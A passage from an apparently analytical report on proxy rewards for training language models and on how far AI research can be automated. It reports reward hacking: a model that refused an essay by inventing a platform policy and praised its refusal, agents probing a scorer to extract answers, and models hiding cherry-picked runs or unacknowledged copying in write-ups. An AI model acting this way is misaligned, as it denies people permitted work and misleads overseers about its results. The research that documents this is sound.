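where M_n is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a normal distribution. M_n is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.85 for 10,000. The table gives the gain in standard deviations of true value.

| Validity of the proxy | 10 candidates | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.50 | 2.31 | 2.92 |
| 0.9 | 1.38 | 2.26 | 3.47 | 4.38 |

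Choosing among 10 candidates with a good proxy gives a better result than choosing among 10,000 with a poor one, which would need about 300,000 candidates to match it. The gain is proportional to the proxy's validity but grows only with roughly the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so adding candidates is a poor substitute for improving the proxy. Automating research makes it easier to generate candidates but doesn't by itself make the proxy more valid.

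The calculation overstates the gain from large numbers of attempts. It treats candidates as independent, but one model's answers tend to resemble one another, so 10,000 of them may offer no more variety than a few hundred independent ones. Scores also have a ceiling, and once many candidates reach it, the proxy can't rank them. The gain is also relative to the candidates' own spread, so if they are all mediocre, the best of them may be too.

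The most serious problem is the assumption that the proxy stays equally informative at extreme scores, so that a higher score always means a higher expected true value. The highest scores may instead come from answers that exploit the proxy's errors. This is more likely with training than with selection, because training teaches the model to produce more answers like those that scored well.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed this directly in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained models on medical and scientific rubrics with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, both that judge and a stronger one, which cost 20 times as much, scored the models' answers to test questions. In medicine, both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31%. It then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept climbing to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21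 points from its peak. A difference in leniency alone could explain a gap between the two judges' scores, but not why the stronger judge's score fell.

Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by randomly leaving out part of each rubric at every training step, so that no trick earned a reward every time. Leaving out about half the criteria shrank the decline in science from 21.5 points to 16.4. The model kept more of its gain, but its peaks were barely higher than with the full rubric.

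### Do model judges hold up under training?

A developer can also skip the rubric and ask a judge model for an overall score. The score is then based on the judge's pretraining and on any examples of good and bad answers its developer trained it on. The reward models described earlier are one kind of judge, and a newer kind reasons in writing before it gives a score.

Liu, Yu and colleagues compared the two versions in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores as the true standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen judges to reproduce them. They then used each small judge to train other models, and used GPT-OSS-120B to score those models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

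| Judge | Agreement with the standard before use (100 = perfect) | The standard's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Large, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
| Large, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell late in training |
| Medium, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Fell late in training |
| Small, reasoning copied from the standard | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Medium, reasoning copied from the standard | 89.3 | Kept rising |

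A judge's accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicted how well it worked in training. Two judges with agreement scores of 86.0 and 85.9 gave opposite results. Among the judges that did not reason, larger ones delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

The answers behind the last two rows are worse than the results suggest. Asked for a 350-word essay on good habits, one trained model refused, invented a platform policy that forbade such essays, marked its response as finished, and added a note praising the refusal. The researchers read 100 of this model's answers and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against it, but the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, still gave such answers high scores.

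The trick even worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, which uses GPT-4.1 to compare answers, the small Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. Anyone who saw only the scores would have thought the model was an excellent writer.

Better models tend to be better judges of ordinary answers. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical data, GPT-5 agreed with the panel of leading models on 92.6% of rubric items, GPT-OSS-20B on 90.4% and GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%. More reasoning has had mixed effects. It raised agreement from 79.9 to 89.3 in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the judges had to reproduce another model's judgments. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compares judges with reference labels on nine sets of tasks, high reasoning effort changed each judge's overall accuracy by at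 most half a point.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If m judges each have validity v, and any two of them correlate with each other at ρ, the validity of their average score is

v × √(m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)).

Ten judges with a validity of 0.3 and independent errors would have a combined validity of 0.71. If the judges' scores correlated at 0.6, the combined validity would be only 0.38. Real judges seem to share many errors. On all seven sets of tasks with graded scores, the judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. Errors in the labels could explain some of that, but developers take a risk if they treat agreement among judges as proof of accuracy.

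### Models that check their own work

A model can also grade its own answers, which removes the need for a separate judge and works even when no stronger model exists. The grades can draw only on what the model has already learned, but they are still useful if it can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one.

Self-marking is risky because the same parameters produce both the answers and the marks. Training can raise the reward by improving the answers or by making the marking more lenient, and the reward doesn't favour better answers over lenient marking. When Dash and colleagues let Command R7B mark itself without safeguards, it came to approve almost everything, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

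They then added several safeguards. The model also trained on marking examples with known correct verdicts, marked each item eight times, practised marking its own recent answers, and was penalised for approving items in answers that had failed overall. With all of these, its score rose to 77.0% after 100 steps. The gain was real but small, and it depended on correct verdicts from outside.

Mathematical proofs are a promising case for self-checking because a proof can be valid or invalid even when there is no final number to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that looks for faults in its own proofs and tries to fix them before submitting an answer. Because a model rewarded for finding faults might invent them, a second check establishes whether they are real. The developers also ran many checks on harder proofs and used the results to train the verifier further, without human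 marking. The model did well on competition problems, but competent checkers eventually agree on whether a proof works, which is not true of arguments about free will.

### Rewarding individual steps

A process reward model scores each step of an answer instead of only the result. A model trained on these scores can learn which step to change when it makes one mistake in a ten-step solution. The labels needed to train a process reward model are hard to get. One widely used dataset needed 800,000 human judgements to cover 12,000 mathematics problems.

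Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, replaced the human judgements with those of a Qwen model, which checked every step of each solution 16 separate times. The majority verdict became the label. A smaller model learned to reproduce these checks and then supplied the reward for training a third model in mathematics. The final test used six sets of problems with known answers.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
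|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% |
| Comparison with the correct final answer | 43.9% |
| Step checker without written explanations | 44.1% |
| Step checker with written explanations | 47.4% |

The best step checker did better than the true answers without access to them, perhaps partly because a correct final answer can hide a faulty step. But some of the test sets are tiny. Voting also removes only random mistakes, so if a model misunderstands a theorem, all 16 checks may contain the same error.

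Other step rewards have failed badly. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on difficult competition problems, using only a process reward model as the reward. The small model's reward rose above 0.9 out of 1, but it solved fewer than 4% of the problems. The researchers attribute about 43% of the rise in reward to style. One process reward model encouraged elaborate but faulty reasoning, and another encouraged answers so short that they contained almost nothing to get wrong. The second also often gave a solution the same high score when the researchers attached it to an unrelated question.

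The reward failed because it could get close to its maximum while the model's accuracy stayed low. The low accuracy itself is not the main finding, since the small model was probably too weak for these problems under any reward. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found that a reward trained without labels took longer to exploit than one trained with them, but the model eventually exploited it too.

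Another kind of step reward ignores whether the steps are correct. *SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) grouped a model's reasoning steps by type and mapped the moves between groups. The reward was higher when neighbouring groups were closely linked and any two groups were only a few moves apart, a pattern that earlier studies had associated with accurate reasoning. Training with this reward raised the average score on four mathematics tests from 64.5% to 72.2%, compared with 71.7% for training with correct answers. It also raised scores on WildBench, a test of open-ended requests.

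Since this reward contains no information about the answer, the training probably drew out ability the model already had, as Yin and colleagues' chat training may have done with mathematics. This suggests that some substitutes for feedback can make a model's existing knowledge more usable without adding to it. Not every reward works, though, since Rahman and colleagues got no improvement when they tried random rewards on their own model.

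### Turning open questions into ones with answers

People have already written down much good reasoning that no program can mark. In *Golden Goose*, Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) turned such text into checkable tasks. GPT-5 removed a key passage from a textbook answer, a proof or a web page and wrote plausible but wrong alternatives. The model being trained had to pick out the original passage, and a program could mark its choice because the text's writer had already supplied the correct answer.

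The method produced more than 700,000 tasks in mathematics, programming and science. Lu and colleagues tried them on a small Qwen model that had stopped improving on existing data. Another 156 training steps on the old data lowered its average in mathematics from 71.7% to 70.4%, while 270 steps with the new tasks included raised it to 73.8%. Most of the tests were not multiple-choice, so the model had learned more than how to rule out wrong answers. In cybersecurity, where no public training tasks of this kind existed, the researchers made 180,000 from web pages. After 100 steps on them, the average score on three tests rose from 74.6% to 79.0%.

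This method works less well where experts disagree. If a program removes a paragraph from an essay on free will, the philosopher's original paragraph counts as the correct answer, whether or not it is true. The model could become very good at continuing a philosopher's argument without becoming better at judging whether it is sound.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, applied a similar idea to creative writing and subjective questions. They took pairs of answers from existing preference data and rewarded a model for picking the preferred one. A program checks the model's choice, but the right answer still depends on somebody's preference. Across seven tests of open-ended work, the larger of their two main models scored 3.3 points higher on average than the same model trained with a reward model. But the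 model's answers became very short unless the researchers also included some reward-model training, so learning to choose between two stories evidently doesn't teach a model everything it needs to write one.

### Is judging easier than producing?

Most of these methods rely on the idea that recognising good work is easier than producing it. If so, a model could supervise work that is better than its own.

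There is some evidence that a model's verdicts can stand in for missing feedback. Dash and colleagues compared two ways of using a stronger model to train Command R7B. Imitating answers written by GPT-OSS-120B raised its IFEval score to 81.9%, while training on verdicts from the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B raised it to 84.2%. Rahman and colleagues had solutions checked by a model the same size as the one that wrote them. Taking the majority of 16 checks improved the resulting step checker's score on an error-finding test from 61.8 to 65.1.

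Other results suggest that judging answers and producing them rely on much the same ability. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that models that answer questions better also judge answers better, and that they judge best on questions they can answer themselves. If that holds generally, judges will be least reliable on the problems where people most need them. But models sometimes misjudge answers even to questions they can solve, according to *S2J* (2025). *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even leading models applied inconsistent standards from one pair of answers to the next, though writing down explicit criteria first helped a lot.

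Advanced proofs can be hard to judge even when there is a right answer, because an error may be so subtle that most checks miss it. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) therefore accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all approve it, and its trained verifier substantially outperformed GPT-5.5 at telling good proofs from bad. If the checks are independent and each has a 30% chance of catching a particular flaw, all eight will miss it only about 6% of the time. But requiring eight approvals also rejects more sound proofs. If each check wrongly rejects a sound proof 5% of the time, only about 66% of sound proofs will pass.

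For some tasks, such as Wei's example of a new diet, judging a proposal is harder than coming up with one. Many business strategies and public policies are also quick to propose and slow to test.

Training can also make judging harder. An essay may be easy to judge when its writer is trying to write well, but much harder when it comes from a process that has tried millions of variations and kept whatever scored highest. The model in training needs to find only one weakness in its judge, which is how a small Llama model could fool much stronger judges.

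### Which failures of feedback can these methods repair?

These substitutes mainly help when feedback is rare, expensive or noisy.

| Substitute | What it repairs | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics | Rare rewards, through partial credit, and some noise | Anything the rubric omits |
| Model judges | The cost of human ratings | Errors that judges share |
| Self-checking | The cost of a separate judge, and random errors if the model votes | The model's own misconceptions |
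| Step rewards | Rare success on long tasks | The need to recognise a good step |
| Reference answers taken from text | The shortage of checkable tasks, and noise in marking | Questions nobody has answered well |

None of these substitutes for feedback settles a dispute about standards. A rubric for philosophy essays can make marking consistent, but only by adopting one view of what makes an essay good.

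Proxies such as rubrics let training go ahead without waiting for late feedback, but they work only as well as they predict the eventual result. Checking those predictions requires some actual results. Doctors can mark a sample of medical answers this week and show a developer where the rubric goes wrong. To test a rubric for five-year business plans, someone would have to wait five years or rely on what experts already believe makes a plan succeed, and those experts may never have had good feedback themselves.

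## Is AI research itself a field with fast, reliable feedback?

AI researchers can find out in an afternoon whether a change to a training program works, far sooner than a company can judge a five-year business plan. But they also choose which problems to work on and decide what odd results mean, and nobody can score those decisions that quickly. If every part of AI research had such fast feedback, companies could automate it however slowly feedback arrived in medicine or politics.

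### Three kinds of research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about automating AI safety research, classifies research by how people can tell whether the results are good.

| Kind of research | Example | What shows whether it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a known metric | Reaching a set loss with less computing power | A number that everyone accepts |
| Ordinary empirical science | Finding out why a model repeats a certain mistake | Experiments, which someone must design and interpret |
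| Conceptual work | Deciding what it would mean for a model to be honest | Argument |

A single project can include all three. A team that wants a model to be a better scientist has to decide what that means, find out which training data help, and then adjust the training recipe until a test score stops rising. Agents could take over the adjustments while people still decide what the test should measure.

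A problem can also move from one row of the table to another. The question of how a weak supervisor could train a student stronger than itself was largely conceptual until researchers defined a score that anyone could try to raise.

### Pretraining loss as a target

Pretraining loss is one of the clearest metrics in AI research. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(ln p_1 + … + ln p_N) / N,

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave the three tokens of a tiny text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 10%, its loss would be 1.46. Researchers also report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 4.3, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

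In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss has most of the properties on Wei's list. Everyone agrees that lower is better, a program can score many models at once, and the score shows small improvements as well as large ones.

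*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes a sample task that shows how such research works. A researcher receives about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, full of spam, cookie notices and machine translations, and must choose 500 million of them to train a very small model. The score is the model's average loss on clean text in those languages. The researcher can try one selection, see which languages the model did badly on, and try another, all on a single chip.

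Verdicts on full-sized models come far more slowly. The LessWrong user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs. Developers therefore test ideas on small models, as the K2 Team did, and extend the results to large ones. They can do this because loss usually falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows:

loss = E + a × C^(−b).

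E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, C is computing power, and a and b depend on the recipe. The danger is that two recipes' curves may cross. Suppose recipe A has a = 1 and b = 0.10, while recipe B has a = 0.95 and b = 0.09. The table shows the removable part of the loss.

| Computing power (small test = 1) | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.628 |
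| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.415 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.251 | 0.274 |

Recipe B wins the small test by 5% but loses by 4% with 10,000 times the computing power. A team could spot the problem by testing several small sizes, but B's advantage shrinks by only about 2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in computing power, a change that random variation between runs could easily hide.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in a 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) that this step can be supervised. For example, a developer could record which small-scale gains survived in larger models and train a model to predict the survivors. Medium-sized runs would supply many cases, but the largest runs would supply few. A company that completed two of the largest runs a year would have ten cases after five years. By the formula for learning a cue, that is enough to detect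 only correlations of about 0.8 or more. A large run also combines many changes, so its result doesn't show which of them helped.

### Agents with a score to raise

Weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of the weak teacher and the strong student, is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model eight times as large. The student had to learn which of two chatbot answers people preferred, without ever seeing people's real choices. Its score was

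gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W),

where W is the teacher's accuracy, S is the accuracy of the student trained with the teacher's help, and C is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on the correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75%, and a properly trained student 80%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. They proposed ideas, trained models, shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a server that returned a score. Each training run took less than two hours, so an agent could learn from one result before designing the next experiment.

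The agents got feedback from the training logs as well as the score. If a method failed because training had become unstable, the agent could see this, fix the settings and run the method again. Wen and colleagues contrast this with automated search that uses only the final score, which might discard the whole idea. Agents did better without a fixed workflow, because they could check a doubtful assumption with a test that used little compute before starting full training. They also did much better when each began with a different, loosely described direction. Without these directions, they soon settled on a few popular methods.

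The comparison with people is uneven because the agents worked for 800 hours in total and could invent methods, while the two researchers tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit predictions without limit, so their final score comes partly from adjusting to that particular test.

Some agents exploited the scoring. They changed their prediction for one example at a time, choosing those they were least sure about, and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Others trained with many random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that set a run's starting point), kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next. On a mathematics version of the task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On a coding version, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, without needing the teacher or the student. The researchers had predicted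 none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours.

The researchers also ran a harder test by applying the methods to new problems. The best method worked on both mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. They then took one of the leading methods, which had been developed with fast feedback on small models, and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It added half a point, which was within the range of chance. They suspect the signal they drew from Sonnet was too weak, because they tried only one simple way of asking which answer was better.

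Competitors in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, try to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. METR (2026) included a low-budget version in its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5, to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic. Jaffe and Sherburn cite METR's earlier NanoGPT work, from July 2026, as evidence that agents are close to expert researchers in what they achieve per dollar on this kind of task. They also cite METR's finding that most progress came from shallow or moderate optimisation, such as tuning settings and adapting known techniques.

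METR's Manish Shetty warns against reading too much into the contest. The model has only 124 million parameters, and a method that speeds up its training may not help a model thousands of times larger. The agents' pretraining data may have included successful techniques, and the public record omits failed attempts by both people and agents. But small contests can produce ideas that are useful for much larger models. The Muon optimiser was used to set an early NanoGPT record, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI later used a version of it to train the far larger Kimi K2.

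### Can models choose good experiments?

An agent that writes code quickly could raise its score just by making more attempts. To test whether models choose experiments well, Jaffe and Sherburn separated the choosing from the coding. In TasteVal, the model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always the same one, runs it and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next. It has 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and up to 120 hours in total.

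Eight tasks cover work such as selecting pretraining data, modelling human preferences and defending models against hostile prompts. For comparison, 24 human experts attempted the tasks with the same coding agent and the same budget, at least two on each task, and the best attempt became the standard. The main measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed,

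both measured at the same score. A model that reaches in 10 hours what took the expert 20 has a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it probably beat the best expert attempts. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Multipliers doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled every 3 months since then.

The models' final scores relative to the experts' doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. This is compatible with the trend in the multiplier because progress on a task slows as the easy gains run out. If an expert's score rises by 10% with each doubling of computing time, a model that needs half as much time to reach the same score will finish only about 10% ahead. The multiplier is the right measure for a company that is short of chips, but it makes the difference in results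 sound larger than it is.

Models were still worse than the experts at telling a real effect from luck, a basic part of empirical science. The best human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned a bad idea halfway. People usually changed one thing at a time.

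Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to use computing time to get it. Since GPT-4 Turbo, models have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess (that the last score will repeat) and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. On the current trend, they would close 90% of the gap around October 2030, so for now they still need to run most of the experiments.

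The tasks give fast, reliable feedback, much as weather forecasting does, since scoring usually takes under ten minutes and involves little noise. To find out how much this feedback helps, the researchers hid the score on four tasks, telling the models that a score existed but not how it worked.

| Model | Multiplier with the score visible | Multiplier with the score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
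| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Hiding the score roughly halved the multiplier, though with only four tasks, chance could explain the drop. The human experts could still see their scores, so the models may have done better relative to them than the last column suggests. Without the score, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data to test on, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. In terms of the earlier calculation, the newer model built proxies with higher validity without help.

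This is some of the best evidence that models can partly replace missing feedback in research. But the task was easier than the one facing a researcher who doesn't know what the goal should be. The hidden score measured a definite, stable goal, and the instructions described it well enough that success did not depend on lucky guesses.

### When a high score is not enough

Raising a score by combining known techniques is different from discovering a new one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time,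 no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. After similar amounts of training time, it achieved only 15% of the gain, apparently by copying methods Sol already had access to.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described some of these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but barely mentioned them in its write-up. Sol left its repeated runs out of its write-up. Keeping only the best scores can make a method look effective when it isn't. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points even if the method has no effect.

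The models also had trouble carrying out a known idea. The SDPO paper was probably in the pretraining data of the newer GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, and Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper directly. None of the three models matched the original result. Astra scored highest of all the models by partly rebuilding the method, without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad results.

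InnovationEval only partly tests work without feedback, because the models could measure whether their method improved performance. But they had no automatic way to check whether the method was new, or whether an improvement came from the idea or from luck. People had to read the code and the models' reasoning to find out.

Other tests have no clear target. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* introduces "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the central question of a good unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade its work. Frontier agents spent six days and thousands of dollars of computing on two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

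Authors are well placed to grade this work because they have spent months on the same question. But they may favour the approach they took, and two papers is a very small sample. A companion post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argues that the tests behind recent excitement cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results. TasteVal's designers acknowledge much the same about their own tasks. The shadow evaluations are useful because they showed both success at engineering and failure at the scientific question within a single project.

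One way to test more papers is to let a program grade them. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) presents ResearchArena, where agents choose an idea, plan and run experiments, and write a paper. The researchers scored the papers with an automated reviewer, then with reviewers who could also inspect the code and other files behind each paper, and checked some by hand. Inspecting the files exposed failures that the automated reviewer's scores missed, so they concluded that nobody should trust that reviewer on its own. They also found that a lack of computing power was not what limited the agents. Training agents to score well with such a reviewer would risk the reward hacking that Liu and colleagues saw with model judges.

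Agents also struggle to predict which projects experts will value. Anthropic researchers built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, each pair with a verdict from experienced researchers. Other researchers agree with the verdicts an estimated 77% of the time. The best model agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. Agents showed a similar weakness on political science proposals and METR's evaluation-design tasks.

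The next step in a project already under way may be easier to judge than a new proposal, because earlier results have narrowed the options. A blog post, *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, reports an Anthropic comparison based on real research sessions. Judges preferred Claude Opus 4.7's proposed next step to the human researcher's in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. But a step that looks better may not work better. TASTE has the same limitation, since it records what experts preferred instead of what the research later achieved.

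### Why TasteVal and InnovationEval point different ways

In two tests within weeks of each other, a model beat the best human attempts in one, and models reached 15% of a human result in the other. Both tests gave the models scores to improve, so whether the models had feedback cannot explain the whole difference.

TasteVal and InnovationEval defined success differently. In TasteVal, any permitted way of reaching a high score counted. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions by originality. Most of those above half the expert's efficiency combined several published techniques, each used roughly as its inventors described it. A few changed a technique structurally, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. Nor did about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. In InnovationEval, a clever combination of existing parts was of little use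 unless it also amounted to a new method.

Human experts were no more inventive under TasteVal's conditions. Of their solutions, 72% combined existing techniques, 20% followed a known recipe with adjusted settings, and 8% modified a technique. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, or the tasks may not require it.

The two evaluations also compared models with different standards. TasteVal compared them with experts who had the same budget. InnovationEval compared them with a successful paper, and failed ideas are rarely published. Most competent teams with the same resources might also fail to find something as good as SDPO. Epoch chose only one paper, and a different one might have given a different figure.

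The separate coding agent in TasteVal is a less likely explanation. Claude Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it designed the experiments and wrote the code itself, compared with 0.84 when a separate agent wrote the code. But InnovationEval's projects were much larger, and models that knew about SDPO still couldn't reproduce its gains.

The results suggest that agents can now do much of the work of improving a known metric but are weaker at finding new methods, interpreting uncertain results and choosing questions. How much this weakness slows AI research depends on how much of the field's progress requires new ideas. Wen and colleagues doubt that taste matters as much as researchers think. In their experiments, a simple trick could outperform an elegant theory, and trying a wide variety of ideas might work as well as good judgement if each can be tested quickly. That argument is persuasive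 for experiments that take two hours, but much less so for those that take three months.

### Has AI made AI research faster?

Benchmarks measure what agents can do alone, but companies combine agents with experienced people, private data and enormous computing power. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

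The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure may be because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others, or because the data understates Anthropic's earlier figures.

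METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

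Outsiders cannot check a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Estimates of the pace of progress also depend on whether unreleased models are counted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that public models alone could show a single jump when Mythos arrived and little change of pace otherwise, but that internal models make this reading hard to sustain.

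The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI started using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Anthropic's models showed no such change then but showed a very similar one in late 2025, perhaps only because Anthropic was getting the same benefit a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's jump, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

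METR accepts part of this account, since it thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If the acceleration was a delayed gain from one training method, Anthropic's progress in 2027 should continue at a faster but steady rate, whereas a gain from AI doing research should grow as the AI improves. The public record since October 2025 is too short to distinguish these explanations.

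The doubling also concerns well-specified tasks, so it is good evidence that research aimed at measurable goals has accelerated, but little evidence about whether the models' judgement is improving at the same rate. Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

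OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that agents do a large amount of their in-house research, as Jaffe and Sherburn note. These reports measure how much work AI does, which can rise much faster than progress. If agents write ten times as many experiments but most test poor ideas, the company may learn little more than before.

### A sudden fall in loss

OpenAI's data on pretraining loss offer a more direct measure, because they don't depend on a changing mix of benchmarks. In November 2026, the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported results for 13 models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss (log-perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At those rates, it fell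 more in the nine months after February 2026 than in the three years before.

This is surprising given how loss depends on computing power. If computing power grows by a steady percentage each year, the removable loss also shrinks by a steady percentage, so each year's fall should be smaller than the last. A fall seven times as fast requires a large jump in computing power, better methods or both.

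AI research agents could have supplied the better methods, but gw proposes a more ordinary cause. OpenAI reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, known as Spud, as the result of two years of research arriving at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of mostly human ideas and then used computing power it had already accumulated. The timing of the break in the data roughly fits this account. AI may still have helped, but a steep fall in loss at one company could have this more ordinary cause, so it cannot by itself show that research has become automated.

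Training text covers almost every subject, so a general improvement in prediction should make a model better informed about law and history as well as programming. Few other quick measures cover as many subjects as loss does. But OpenAI's test sample consists entirely of code, so a company that trained on more code would lower its loss on that sample without its models learning anything more about law.

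Even on a broad sample, average loss can barely reflect improvement on the tokens that matter most. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on judgement, such as the word stating whether an argument succeeds. If a model cut its loss on those tokens from 4 to 2, its average loss would fall by only 0.002, about a month's progress at OpenAI's earlier pace. Better prediction of punctuation could lower the average by just as much. Lower loss also means more accurate prediction of what people wrote, including their mistakes.

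OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use loss to set limits on how quickly they advance. Kaplan argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, and that companies could easily game it. A limit on loss would also push them to do more reinforcement learning. For the same reasons, a research agent told to lower loss could succeed while the finished model improved very little.

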